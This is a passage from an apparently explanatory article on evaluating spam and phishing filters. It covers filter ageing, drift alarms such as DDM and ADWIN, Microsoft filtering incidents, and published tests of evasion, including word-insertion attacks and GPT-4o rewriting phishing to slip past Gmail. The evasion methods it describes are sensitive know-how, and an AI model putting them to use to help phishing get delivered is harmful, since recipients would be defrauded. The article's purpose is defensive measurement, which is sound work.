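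Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, trained an ordinary spam filter on the earliest 2,000 messages of a TREC collection spanning 1993 to 2006 and tested it on the rest, year by year. Its performance generally fell over time. A similar classifier for fake Amazon reviews, trained on the earliest 2,000 reviews and tested on later ones up to 2012, showed no such decline. The researchers suggest that fake reviewers changed their methods less than spammers did. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how either group's methods changed.

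The proportion of spam in the TREC test years also varied, from 20.7% to 39.4%. To make the years comparable, Benfield and colleagues used a score called P4 that takes account of both kinds of mail. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the counts of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives:

- P4 = 4 × TP × TN / (4 × TP × TN + (TP + TN) × (FP + FN))

P4 is fairer than F1 because a filter that flags everything as spam scores zero. But P4 still depends on the mix of spam and legitimate mail. A filter that gets 10% of each wrong would score about 0.86 in the year with the least spam and 0.90 in the year with the most. Small changes in P4 from year to year may therefore come from the mix of mail rather than the filter.

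Outside spam filtering, detectors can lose accuracy quickly when attackers are able to replace everything the detector checks. *DRIFT* (2026) covers detectors of the machine-generated domain names that malware uses to contact its operators. Detectors trained on names from 2017 missed many later names. Those trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but deteriorated within a year or two. Spammers have less freedom because their messages still have to make sense to a reader.

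### Spam written by language models

Language models make it easy for spammers to change their wording. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how the email security company and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago measured how much spammers used these models in unsolicited and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained detectors to recognise machine-written text and assumed that people had written everything sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They therefore counted any earlier message that a detector flagged as a false positive, and used these to calculate the detector's error rate.

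By April 2025, language models were writing 51% of the spam in the study but only 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment. These estimates depend on a detector that may also be losing accuracy over time. If people have picked up habits of style from chatbots since 2022, the detector will flag more human writing as machine-written than it did in the earlier mail.

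It is less clear whether machine-written spam gets past filters more often. Barracuda found it more formal and more grammatical than human-written spam, and said that these qualities "likely" help it avoid detection. A filter that had learned to treat bad English as a sign of spam would lose a useful clue. Hao, the study's lead author, also says in Columbia Engineering's account of the research that AI makes spam harder to detect. But neither account reports what share of each kind of message filters let through. The study could not easily have measured this, because it used messages that Barracuda had already detected.

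Mail that has passed a filter is the subject of Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report*, which uses phishing messages reported by the security company's customers. Language models had written between 1% and 4% of these for most of 2025. The share jumped to 56% in December and was 40% in January 2026. The rise might mean that machine-written phishing had become better at passing filters, or only that criminals were sending more of it. To tell which, one would need to know its share of all incoming phishing:

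- relative pass rate = (*d* / (1 − *d*)) / (*i* / (1 − *i*))

Here *d* is the machine-written share of delivered phishing and *i* is the machine-written share of incoming phishing. If *i* was also 56% in December, filters delivered machine-written phishing at the same rate as other phishing. If *i* was 30%, they delivered it at about three times the rate.

Barracuda's figures can't fill the gap. Setting *i* at its 51% for spring 2025 and *d* at Hoxhunt's 4% would imply that machine-written messages were 25 times less likely to pass, which is hard to believe. Barracuda's figure is for spam in general and Hoxhunt's is for phishing, and the two companies may also recognise machine writing differently. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026), the signs in Hoxhunt's data included descriptive comments in a message's HTML. A sender who deleted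 the comments might escape the count, and a popular tool that added them could make the count jump suddenly.

### Rules for testing a filter's age

Two biases invalidate a large fraction of published results on detecting attacks, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). Temporal bias occurs when some training data are newer than the test data. Spatial bias occurs when the test data have an unrealistic ratio of malicious to legitimate items. TESSERACT, an evaluation framework from malware research, gives formal rules for avoiding both.

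The first requirement is to train the filter on older messages and test it on newer ones. Ling-Spam's 0.86% error came from cross-validation, in which a tester splits a collection into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Unless the parts are in date order and the training parts always come first, the filter learns from messages that arrived after the ones it is tested on. The same rule applies to every choice that depends on the data, including the threshold and the list of words the filter uses. Martins da Cruz and Cormack followed it by using only the training months when they looked for clues to a message's age.

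The legitimate mail used in each test must date from the same period as the spam, and both should come from the mailboxes of the people the filter will serve. Otherwise a filter can score well by recognising an old mail server or messages written by linguists.

The proportions of spam and legitimate mail in a test set should match those the filter will meet in use. In tests by Jáñez-Martino and colleagues, a filter trained on the SpamAssassin collection had an overall error of 24% on TREC07 and 11% on CSDMC, although it missed about a third of the spam in both. Its false-positive rate was higher on TREC07, at 6.7% against 0.5%, but most of the gap in overall error arose because two thirds of TREC07 is spam, compared with one third of CSDMC. Publishing both the false-positive rate and the share of spam missed lets readers recalculate the overall error for their own mix of mail.

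A single test period can't show ageing, however the tester divides it. A series of later periods can also mislead, because spam is harder to detect in some months than in others. Suppose a filter trained in January misses 2% of February's spam and 5% of August's. If a second copy, trained on a similar amount of mail from July, misses 4% of August's spam, then only one of the three extra percentage points comes from the first copy's age. The other two would have appeared even with a fresh filter.

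## Detecting a decline while the filter is running

Comparing an ageing filter with a fresh one shows how much accuracy it has lost, but by then users have already put up with the errors. Operators want to detect a decline within days, or even minutes. Some alarms compare the filter's verdicts with true labels, which measures errors directly but requires somebody to supply the labels first. Others use figures that the mail system records anyway, such as the share of mail it flags. These alarms react at once, but harmless changes in the mail can also set them off.

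### Tracking errors on labelled mail

If a filter learns continuously, the operator can track its errors as in the TREC tests, by recording how it classifies each labelled message before it trains on that message. Researchers call this test-then-train evaluation. The running error rate is a fair measure because the filter is always tested on messages it has not yet trained on.

It is best to keep separate running error rates for spam and legitimate mail, because a combined rate also changes with the proportion of spam.

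The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, raises an alarm when the error rate climbs too far above its best level:

1. After each labelled message, calculate the error rate so far, *r*, and its standard deviation, *s* = √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*), where *n* is the number of labelled messages so far.
2. Remember the values of *r* and *s* from the point when their sum was lowest. These are *r*min and *s*min.
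3. If *r* + *s* reaches *r*min + 2*s*min, issue a warning and start saving messages.
4. If *r* + *s* reaches *r*min + 3*s*min, raise the alarm, train a new filter on the saved messages, and start counting again.

Suppose that at its best the filter missed 20 of 1,000 labelled spam messages. Its false-negative rate was 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, so the alarm level is about 3.3%. If it hid one of 1,000 legitimate messages, its false-positive rate was 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the alarm level is about 0.4%. The method adds the current standard deviation to the error rate before comparing it with the alarm level, so the alarm can come slightly before the error rate itself reaches that level.

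On the example day, delivered spam would have to grow from 12,000 messages to about 20,000 to reach its alarm level, while hidden legitimate mail would have to quadruple, from 400 to 1,600. The operator would need about 20,000 labelled legitimate messages for the false-positive alarm to also respond to an increase of about two-thirds.

With only 1,000 legitimate messages, the false-positive alarm is also unreliable. In a simpler check, graders label a new batch of 1,000 legitimate messages each week, and the alarm sounds at four errors. A filter with an unchanged rate of 0.1% would set it off in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the rate had risen to 0.4%, the check would miss the increase in 43% of weeks. The Drift Detection Method has a further problem when errors are this rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, the first 1,000 legitimate messages have a 37% chance of containing no errors.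 In that case, *r*min and *s*min are both zero, and the next legitimate message the filter hides triggers the alarm.

The method is also slow to react after a long good period, because the running rate includes every message since the last reset. If the false-negative rate jumps from 2% to 5% after 1,000 labelled spam messages, the alarm typically comes about 420 messages later. If the same jump happens after 10,000 messages, the alarm takes about 1,000 messages. However, a long history helps the method detect small changes. After only 1,000 messages, the alarm would probably never respond to a permanent rise from 2% to 2.5%.

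ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), introduced by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, discards old results instead. It keeps a window of recent verdicts and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part, trying many different split points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The operator can treat this as an alarm if the newer part has the higher error rate. For parts of *n*₀ and *n*₁ messages in a window of *n*, the difference must exceed:

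- √(2*vL* / *m*) + 2*L* / (3*m*)

Here *v* is the window's overall error rate times one minus that rate, *m* is 1 / (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁), and *L* is ln(2 ln(*n*) / δ). The setting δ controls how easily the alarm sounds, and 0.002 is a common default.

With 1,000 messages in each part of the window, ADWIN would raise an alarm only if a false-negative rate of 2% rose to about 7%, or a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose to about 4%. The differences must be this large because ADWIN checks many splits and has to avoid a false alarm on any of them. With 100,000 legitimate messages in each part, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.19% would be enough. ADWIN is therefore better suited to mail with plentiful labels, such as spam from honeypots, than to legitimate mail that people have graded by hand.

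Both methods detect a decline only after errors have happened. Henke, Santos and colleagues (2021) object in *Spam Detection Based on Feature Evolution to Deal with Concept Drift* that by the time accuracy has dropped enough to notice, users have already suffered some harm. Labels that arrive late, such as users' reports, add to the delay.

### Alarms that need no labels

The signals in the table are available when mail arrives or soon afterwards. Each can change when the filter gets worse, but also for other reasons.

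| Signal | Possible sign of decline | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | More messages just below the threshold | A newsletter season |
| Share of mail flagged | A sudden rise or fall | A change in how much spam arrives |
| Features, such as words and links | Many that were absent from the training mail | A large campaign that the filter handles well |
| Complaints | More reports of spam | A company mailing its whole customer list |

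The share of mail flagged can be misleading when newsletters surge before Christmas. Suppose 200,000 newsletters that people want are added to the example day's million messages, and the filter hides only 0.1% of them. The share flagged falls from 58.8% to 49.1%. An operator who assumed the usual mix of mail would wrongly conclude that the catch rate had fallen from 98% to about 82%.

A real decline may be much harder to see. If the false-negative rate rose from 2% to 5%, the share flagged would fall only to 57.0%. It would fall just as far if spam went from 60% of incoming mail to 58.2%, a much smaller change than the daily swings in Eide's record of his own mail.

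A large campaign can cause a false alarm and hide a real decline at the same time. Suppose spammers double the day's spam by sending 600,000 copies of one crude advertisement, and the filter catches them all. The scores, the features and the share of mail flagged all change sharply, which can set off an alarm even though none of the copies reach users. If the filter meanwhile starts to miss 4% of the other spam instead of 2%, twice as much spam gets through as usual, but the overall false-negative rate is still 2%. An alarm based on that rate would not sound, even with perfect labels. Calculating the rate with each campaign counted once, as well as with every copy counted, helps reveal the decline.

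Scores give more detail than the share of messages flagged, because an operator can compare their whole distribution with an earlier period's. The operator must then decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. With a million messages in each period, a shift of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions. Ordinary weeks probably differ by more than that, so it is better to base the alarm level on how much the scores usually vary from week to week.

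Henke and colleagues examined whether a filter's errors increase with the share of new features. They trained a filter on 1,000 messages, mostly from late 2002 and January 2003, and left it unchanged for a year. Its error rate eventually reached 22.03%, but in the first few months it did not rise with the share of new features. In February 2003, 43% of the features were new and the error rate was 3.07%. In April, 55% were new but the error rate was only 1.09%. These rates come from about nine and six errors, and legitimate mail fell from half of the test messages in February to a quarter in April, so the improvement may not be real. Even so, an alarm based on new features would have rated April worse than February, with no evidence that it was.

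The researchers therefore proposed a different alarm, based on how closely each new message resembles typical training mail. The system stores messages with a similarity below 0.55 and later uses them to retrain the filter. They tested it on eight people's mail from 2012 and 2013, updating the filter this way every month. Its average error rate differed by about one percentage point from that of an ideal filter trained on mail from the same month as the test. However, they chose the 0.55 cutoff using mail from the first four test months, and they updated the filter monthly anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence for regular updates than for the alarm's ability to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

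Complaints are a closer measure of real errors because they come from people who have seen the mail, but their number also changes with the volume of mail and with how much of it the filter hides.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A filter can remain very good at ranking spam above legitimate mail while its fixed threshold produces several times the intended false-positive rate. The clearest recent evidence comes from malware detection. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a classifier on three months of data and tested it on the next eleven. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking, never fell below 0.9986. But the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At a rate of 0.62%, a spam filter would hide 2,480 legitimate messages on the example day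 instead of 400.

The AUC can't reveal this kind of fault because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but more harmless programs would cross a fixed threshold.

The high AUC also hid weaker detection of new threats. Malware from families the classifier had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The classifier caught between 70% and 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families.

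Canale recommends monitoring the number of alerts the threshold produces instead of the AUC. This works less well for mail, because most flagged messages are spam. On the example day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% would increase the number of flagged messages by only 0.35%, far less than the normal variation in spam. Monitoring would work better on mail from trusted senders, which the filter should hardly ever flag. If the false-positive rate rose as much for their mail as for everyone else's, the number of their messages flagged would rise sixfold.

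### Attacks on the alarm itself

A spammer who knows that an operator looks for unfamiliar mail can try to evade that check as well as the filter. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested such attacks on malware detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026). In their tests, a classifier judges each program, and a drift detector separately ranks programs by how unusual they look compared with the training data. An analyst then inspects the 500 most unusual. An attack succeeds only if the classifier judges a malicious program harmless and the program is not among those 500.

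The researchers assumed that the attacker knew a tenth of the original training programs and could add features to a program but not remove any, since removing them might break it. The attacker practised on a substitute model and applied the same change to every malicious program. With no drift detector, allowing larger changes made the attack more successful. In one collection, its success rate rose from 78% to 100%.

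With a detector called CADE added, larger changes to a program sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of each class in the training data, and heavily altered programs looked unlike either malicious or harmless ones. Another detector, Transcendent, can rank programs by their distance from the boundary between the two classes. Large changes were often more successful against it because a heavily altered program could be far enough on the harmless side to look like a typical harmless program.

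These results suggest that a drift detector can make evasion harder, but that how well it protects a filter depends on exactly what it measures and how much an analyst can inspect. The 500 programs made up about 8% of the month's programs in one collection and 12% in the other. On the example day, 8% of the mail would be 80,000 messages, far more than anyone could read. If analysts inspected a smaller share, an attacker would avoid notice more easily.

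### Failures too brief for a daily average

Some failures end before an alarm based on daily figures can go off. Microsoft's *The dip*, a post in which Zink passes on an observation from the company MailChannels, describes how a filter with an advertised catch rate of 98% can behave. It catches about 99% of spam most of the time, but when a new sender starts a new kind of campaign, the rate drops to 50% or less for five or ten minutes, sometimes longer, until the filter learns to recognise the campaign.

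Suppose the catch rate falls from 99% to 50% for ten minutes and spam arrives at a steady rate all day. The daily catch rate drops by only a third of a percentage point, to 98.66%, but delivered spam rises by about a third, from 6,000 messages on the example day to about 8,040. The extra spam arrives during those ten minutes, when users get about 50 times as much as usual. Three such dips would bring the daily figure down to the advertised 98%.

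Spam volume will probably rise during the dip, because the campaign that causes it also adds mail. If five times as much spam as usual arrived during those ten minutes, the daily catch rate would fall to about 97.3% and delivered spam would nearly triple.

An operator can detect a dip with few labels by counting missed spam every ten minutes. Suppose honeypots receive 30 spam messages in each interval. A filter with a 99% catch rate would miss an average of 0.3 of them, while one with a 50% catch rate would miss 15. An alarm set at four misses would almost certainly detect a drop from 99% to 50%, and would give a false alarm about once a month if misses were independent. But it would not detect a campaign that avoided the honeypots.

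Zink concluded that filters should also be judged on how quickly they learn to recognise new spam. Two filters that each catch 98% of a day's spam can feel very different to users if one misses a little throughout the day and the other lets it through in bursts.

### When an update causes the errors

Error rates can also jump because the operator has changed the filter. In February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, began to quarantine legitimate mail as phishing. According to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the cause was an updated rule about web links, meant to detect more sophisticated spam and phishing. The problem lasted from 00:26 UTC on 5 February until 14:00 UTC on 12 February, after Microsoft had released the remaining messages.

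It is less clear how long Microsoft took to notice the problem. An early report, MalwareTips' *Microsoft Exchange Online Flags Customers Legitimate Email as Phishing* (2026), put the start at 15:31 UTC on 5 February, about 15 hours after the start time in the final notice. If the later time was when Microsoft learned of the problem, it took about 15 hours to detect it and another week to fix it.

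In November 2026, Microsoft's consumer email services, Outlook.com and Hotmail, refused some legitimate mail after an update to their spam rules. According to Heaton's *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (2026), Microsoft said the incident lasted 65 hours, from 18:00 on 6 November to 11:02 on 9 November, UK time. However, the email security company MailRoute had already logged refusals on 5 November. On 7 November, senders were reporting returned messages and Microsoft had still not confirmed a cause, according to WindowsForum's *Outlook.com and Hotmail Reject Emails With 550 Errors* (2026).

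Microsoft found the fault after user feedback and withdrew the update, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *已修复：微软承认Outlook误拦正常邮件，被拒邮件需重新发送* (2026). The servers had refused the messages, so Microsoft could not recover them and senders had to resend them. The February fault lasted longer but did less permanent damage, because Microsoft still had the quarantined mail.

The November fault mostly affected senders without a DMARC record, a public setting that tells receiving servers how to check mail from a domain. The testing firm DMARKOFF sent a message from a domain without the record to 16 mailboxes, all of which refused it. Heaton recounts that all 16 accepted the same message after the firm added a basic record. An operator who counted refusals separately for domains with and without the record would probably have seen a sudden jump, which a count of mail in junk folders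 would not have shown.

In May 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online also marked mail from Gmail senders as spam, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Cyber Security News reported that in September an anti-spam check flagged safe links nested inside other links and quarantined some of the messages. Faults like these should be easier to detect than gradual ageing, because the operator knows when each update went out and can compare the figures from before and after. Testing a new rule on copies of live mail could reveal a fault before anyone loses a message.

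### What to do when an alarm sounds

An operator should normally confirm the decline with fresh labels before changing the filter. For delivered spam, a small random sample of the inbox may be enough. If the false-negative rate had doubled from 2% to 4% on the example day, a sample of 1,000 inbox messages would contain about 57 spam messages instead of 29, too large a difference for chance to explain. Confirming a rise in false positives requires a sample weighted towards hidden mail just above the threshold, or a check of mail from trusted senders. But if the server has started to refuse much more mail right after an update, it is safer to undo the update before investigating, because more messages are permanently lost every hour it stays in place.

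The next step is to split the errors by type of sender and by language. Suppose 5% of the spam is in Dutch, and the filter suddenly misses 42% of it instead of 2%. The overall false-negative rate doubles to 4%, although nothing has changed for the other 95%. Lowering the threshold for everyone would hide more legitimate mail in every language to fix a problem that affects only Dutch. The split can also reveal a false alarm. If the filter has always been worse at catching Dutch spam and more of it starts arriving, the overall rate will rise even though the rate for each language stays the same.

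If the errors began with an update, the operator should roll it back, release any mail it wrongly quarantined, and tell senders whose mail the server refused. If there was no update, the labelled sample shows whether a new threshold would help. When spam still scores above legitimate mail but all the scores have shifted, moving the threshold can restore the intended false-positive rate within minutes. The scores of Canale's malware classifier shifted in this way during its two bad months.

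A new threshold won't help much if the new spam scores about the same as legitimate mail. The filter then has to learn from recent examples of both. In Canale's experiment, monthly retraining kept the share of malware caught between 96% and 99.5%. Retraining takes longer than the other remedies. It can also make matters worse if an attacker has planted misleading messages in the training mail, so the operator should keep the old version in case it has to be restored.

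## Measuring how often altered spam gets through

An operator can test how a filter would cope with an evasion attack before one happens by altering some spam, running it through the filter and counting how many messages are delivered. The result depends heavily on what the tester lets the simulated attacker do. In published tests, the effect ranges from a drop of a percentage point or two in accuracy to the filter missing every spam message it used to catch.

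### Attack success rate

The tester starts with spam that the filter catches, alters it, and runs the altered versions through the same filter at the same threshold. The attack success rate is the share that now gets delivered:

- attack success rate = caught messages that pass after alteration / messages caught before alteration

Suppose a filter catches 980 of 1,000 spam messages, and 294 of those 980 pass after alteration. The attack success rate is 294 / 980, or 30%. The filter still stops 686 of the original 1,000, so its catch rate under attack is 68.6%, down from 98%. The two figures are linked:

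- catch rate under attack = catch rate × (1 − attack success rate)

This assumes that the 20 messages the filter missed at the start still get through, as they would if left unaltered. They don't count towards the attack success rate because they needed no alteration. Including them would give 314 of 1,000, or 31.4%, and would count the filter's ordinary misses as successful attacks.

A reader needs both figures. If a weaker filter catches 500 of the 1,000 messages and 100 of those pass after alteration, its attack success rate is 20%, which looks better than the first filter's 30%. But under attack it stops only 400 messages, while the first filter stops 686.

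Neither figure predicts how much spam users will receive. On the example day, the filter catches 588,000 of 600,000 spam messages. At an attack success rate of 30%, it would deliver another 176,400 if spammers altered all their spam, but only 17,640 if they altered a tenth of it. A spammer who finds one version that passes can send it a million times, but the test counts that version only once.

### What to report beside the rate

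A 30% success rate is hard to interpret without the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, suggest stating separately what the attacker knows about the training mail, the features the filter uses, the learning method, the learned weights and any feedback the filter gives. An attacker who knows every weight can find the most damaging changes directly and will usually do better than one who has to guess, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker in the test knew too little about the filter.

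The number of queries matters because a spammer can open an account behind the filter, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. If each new version of a message had an independent 30% chance of passing, five queries would give an 83% chance that at least one version passed. A test that allows one query per message therefore measures something different from a test that allows five, even on the same filter.

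Testers can measure the size of a change by the number of words added or the share of characters altered. This is harder when a language model rewrites the whole message, since almost every word may change while the spammer's request stays the same. In that case, publishing the model's instructions is more informative.

The altered message must also still work for the spammer. Suppose 94 of the 294 messages that passed had become unreadable or lost their link. Only 200 would be useful, so the attack success rate would fall from 30% to about 20%. Programs can check whether a link remains, but people have to judge whether the message still makes sense and asks for the same thing.

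Finally, the tester should give the filter's false-positive rate during the test, because a filter that treats all mail as spam has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, so that the filter catches 990 of the original messages and only 99 of those pass after alteration. The attack success rate drops from 30% to 10%, but if the change also raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the filter hides ten times as much legitimate mail.

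### Adding words from legitimate mail

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer had to add to a message to get it past two kinds of filter. The added words were typical of legitimate mail, and the original text was unchanged. One filter used Naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which learns a weight for each word much as logistic regression does.

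An attacker who got no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. The attack success rate is 50% in both cases, so reporting only that rate would hide the advantage of being able to send test messages. For the filter that catches 980 of 1,000 messages, a 50% success rate would cut the catch rate to 49%.

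Later summaries disagree about whether the attack works without feedback. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, reports that Lowd and Meek found Naive Bayes extremely vulnerable with or without feedback. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that adding random or common words without feedback did not work. The difference probably comes from the choice of words. Words drawn at random from a dictionary are rare in legitimate mail, so they do little to make a message look legitimate, and very common words appear in spam too. Words that are common in ordinary writing but rare in spam work much better, and adding them gets half the blocked spam delivered. A threat model therefore needs to specify how the attacker chooses the added words.

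### Plotting performance against attack strength

The figures of 30 and 150 words are each one point on a security evaluation curve, which plots a filter's performance against the strength of the attack, such as the maximum number of words the attacker may change. At zero changes, the curve shows the result of an ordinary test, and it falls as the attack gets stronger. A filter whose curve falls slowly forces the spammer to change more of each message to get it through.

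Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for spam filters using the first 20,000 messages of the TREC 2007 collection in order of arrival. They trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. They compared logistic regression with a linear support vector machine (SVM), each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. All eight classifiers give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words present in a message.

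The simulated attacker knew every weight and could insert or disguise any word, up to a fixed number of words per message. For a classifier that adds up weights, the best attack makes the changes with the largest effect first, so it is simple to calculate. Suppose a message scores 2.5 points above the threshold. If the most effective changes lower the score by 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points, those four will get it delivered. If no change lowers the score by more than 0.1 points, the attacker needs at least 26 changes.

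The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve only for false-positive rates between 0% and 10%, so the largest possible area was 0.1. Without an attack, all eight classifiers performed very similarly, so an ordinary test would have given a designer no reason to prefer one. Their performance diverged as more words were changed, with logistic regression using 20,000 words clearly the best throughout. The first classifier to reach an area of zero did so at about 30 changed words, and all eight had reached it by about 50. At that point, none could catch any of the altered spam without marking more than 10% of legitimate mail as spam.

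*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) supports the explanation that evenly spread weights make a filter harder to evade. In its experiments on the same collection with a 1,000-word vocabulary, only two of the classifiers became harder to evade. Both had learned more even weights, so the attacker had to change more words to lower a message's score by the same amount.

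Like the area under the whole ROC curve, the area between false-positive rates of 0% and 10% mostly reflects thresholds that few operators would use. A filter could catch no altered spam at false-positive rates up to 0.1% and still score 0.099 out of 0.1 if it caught all of it at higher rates. Operators would learn more by plotting the catch rate at their own threshold. If the attack changes only spam, the false-positive rate is the same at every point on that plot.

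The attack was also easier to simulate than to carry out. Biggio and colleagues could switch words on or off in the list the classifier received, without writing any messages. That is suitable for testing the worst case, but it doesn't show whether a person could still read an advertisement with 30 disguised words. A real spammer would also rarely know the classifier's weights.

### Six neural filters and three old collections

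Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested newer kinds of classifier on the SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007 collections. They trained five neural networks from scratch: an LSTM, which reads words in order; an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some words more influence; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns; a plain dense network; and a transformer. The sixth filter was DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text.

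The researchers altered characters, words and sentences. They also had GPT-3.5 write 500 complete spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The table gives each filter's accuracy after training on the Enron collection.

| Filter | No attack | Words replaced by an unknown token | Synonyms | Characters inserted | Sentences added | Generated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 96.3% | 64.4% | 85.3% | 45.6% |
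| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 97.4% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.8% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 88.8% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 81.1% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 60.4% | 32.2% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.0% |

Replacing words with synonyms did little damage, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym. DistilBERT's published counts for the sentence attack are identical to the dense network's counts for a different attack, so at least one entry may be a copying error.

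These figures measure accuracy, which combines errors on spam and legitimate mail, so none of them is an attack success rate. The researchers altered both kinds of mail, for example by adding a spam-like sentence to an ordinary message. When the LSTM's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4%, it made about 2,900 more errors on a set of 6,744 messages that was roughly half spam. The attack success rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the new errors were legitimate mail marked as spam, to about 90%, if they were all delivered spam.

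The ranking of the filters is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on how the researchers chose which words to alter. They measured how strongly the LSTM associated each word with spam, then used the same choices against all six filters, so the attack was designed around the LSTM's weaknesses. They also tried choosing words by replacing each one in turn and measuring how the LSTM's score for the whole message changed. With this method, DistilBERT's accuracy under the same unknown-token attack was 90.4% instead of 55.4%, while the dense network's fell from 81.1% to 74.9%.

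Hotoğlu and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't see inside the filter. The attacker does see a numerical score, however, whereas a spammer testing a live mailbox usually learns only which folder a message landed in. Without access to the scores, the attacker would need more queries or would have to practise on a substitute filter.

The altered spam may no longer be useful to a spammer. Replacing a word with a token the filter doesn't recognise is a convenient way to simulate an unfamiliar spelling, but a spammer has to send something a person can read. In the paper's examples of character changes, "localhost" becomes "loscahblhost" after a moderate number of insertions and "locvvqojt" after heavy replacement. The researchers acknowledge that a long list of target words can change much of a message, and that it is hard to verify whether the result is still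 spam.

The generated messages are a different kind of test because they are new, rather than altered versions of messages the filter had caught. Half were spam, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and five of the six filters did worse. The age of the training mail may have contributed more to this than machine writing did. The filters had learned from Enron's legitimate mail, which is more than twenty years old, and were then tested on modern messages about team-building events and project meetings. A set of recent messages written by people would have helped to separate the two effects.

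The other two collections have the same limitation, since their newest mail dates from 2007. The researchers also removed links, numbers and punctuation before training. A current filter can check where a link leads and whether the sender is genuine, and changing a message's words affects neither check. The results are therefore useful for comparing how different alterations affect filters that read only text, but they are weak evidence of how often altered spam would pass a complete mail system in 2026.

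### Phishing rewritten for Gmail

*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of rewritten phishing on a live service, in which Gmail's F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.888. *AURA* cites the test as evidence that existing detectors get markedly worse on such mail. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) goes further and concludes that traditional filters "fail" against it, though Gmail's score fell substantially without collapsing.

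Afane and colleagues sent 600 phishing messages from a public collection and 600 legitimate messages from online discussions and newsletters to Gmail accounts, and recorded whether each one reached the inbox or the spam folder. They then used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite the phishing messages to make them harder to detect, while keeping the sender and the request. In one version, GPT-4o received only instructions, and in another it also received three examples. The F1 of 0.888 comes from the version with examples.

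The labels for correctly identified phishing and correctly identified legitimate messages seem to be swapped in the published table. The researchers rewrote only the phishing emails, yet the count labelled "correctly identified phishing emails" stays at 573 throughout, while the count for legitimate messages falls from 589 to 483. Only the second count adds up to the 600 phishing emails when combined with the number labelled as missed phishing. Gmail therefore appears to have caught 589 of the original phishing emails and 483 of the versions rewritten with examples. With the labels corrected, its F1 score falls from 0.969 to 0.870, slightly more than the published drop.

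The table below interprets the results in the same way for all three mail filters tested. The attack success rate is a range because the published totals don't show whether the phishing emails each filter missed at first also got through after rewriting.

| Filter | Legitimate mail flagged | Original phishing caught | Rewritten phishing caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 4.5% | 98.2% | 80.5% | 18–20% |
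| Proofpoint | 7.0% | 98.7% | 84.2% | 15–16% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.3% | 96.0% | 77.5% | 19–23% |

When GPT-4o rewrote phishing messages without examples, Gmail caught 93.2% of them, and the attack success rate was 5% to 7%. Giving GPT-4o three examples roughly tripled the success rate. "Rewritten by a language model" is therefore too vague to describe an attack, even when the model and the original messages are the same.

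Gmail's false-positive rate of 4.5% suggests that the test differed from normal use. At that rate, Gmail would hide 18,000 legitimate messages on the example day. Resending the messages for the test may have raised the rate, because even a harmless newsletter can look suspicious when it doesn't come from its original server. If the test conditions made every message more likely to be marked as spam, rewritten phishing might get through more often in real use than it did in the test. But a criminal's sending address might have a worse reputation than the researchers' accounts did, which would make the phishing less likely to get through.

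It is also unclear how much of the decline was due to the language model. The phishing emails came from a public collection, so filters may have learned to recognise some of the original texts, and any thorough rewriting would make those texts unfamiliar. A version rewritten by people would have shown whether the model was better than people at evading filters, or only quicker.

### Filters that use language models

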